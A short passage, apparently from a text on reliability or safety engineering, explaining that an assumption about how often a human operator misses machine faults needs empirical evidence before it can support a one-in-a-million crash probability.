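Explicit assumptions can still be hard to justify, especially when they concern people. Suppose a human operator has to recover the one-in-a-million machine from its faults. If the model puts no limits on the operator's behavior, the worst case is an operator who never responds, and the crash probability is 0.001. Reducing it to one in a million requires assuming that the operator misses fewer than about one fault in 1,000, even if the machine faults no more often than expected. This assumption needs evidence from operators under realistic conditions, including long periods in which nothing goes wrong.
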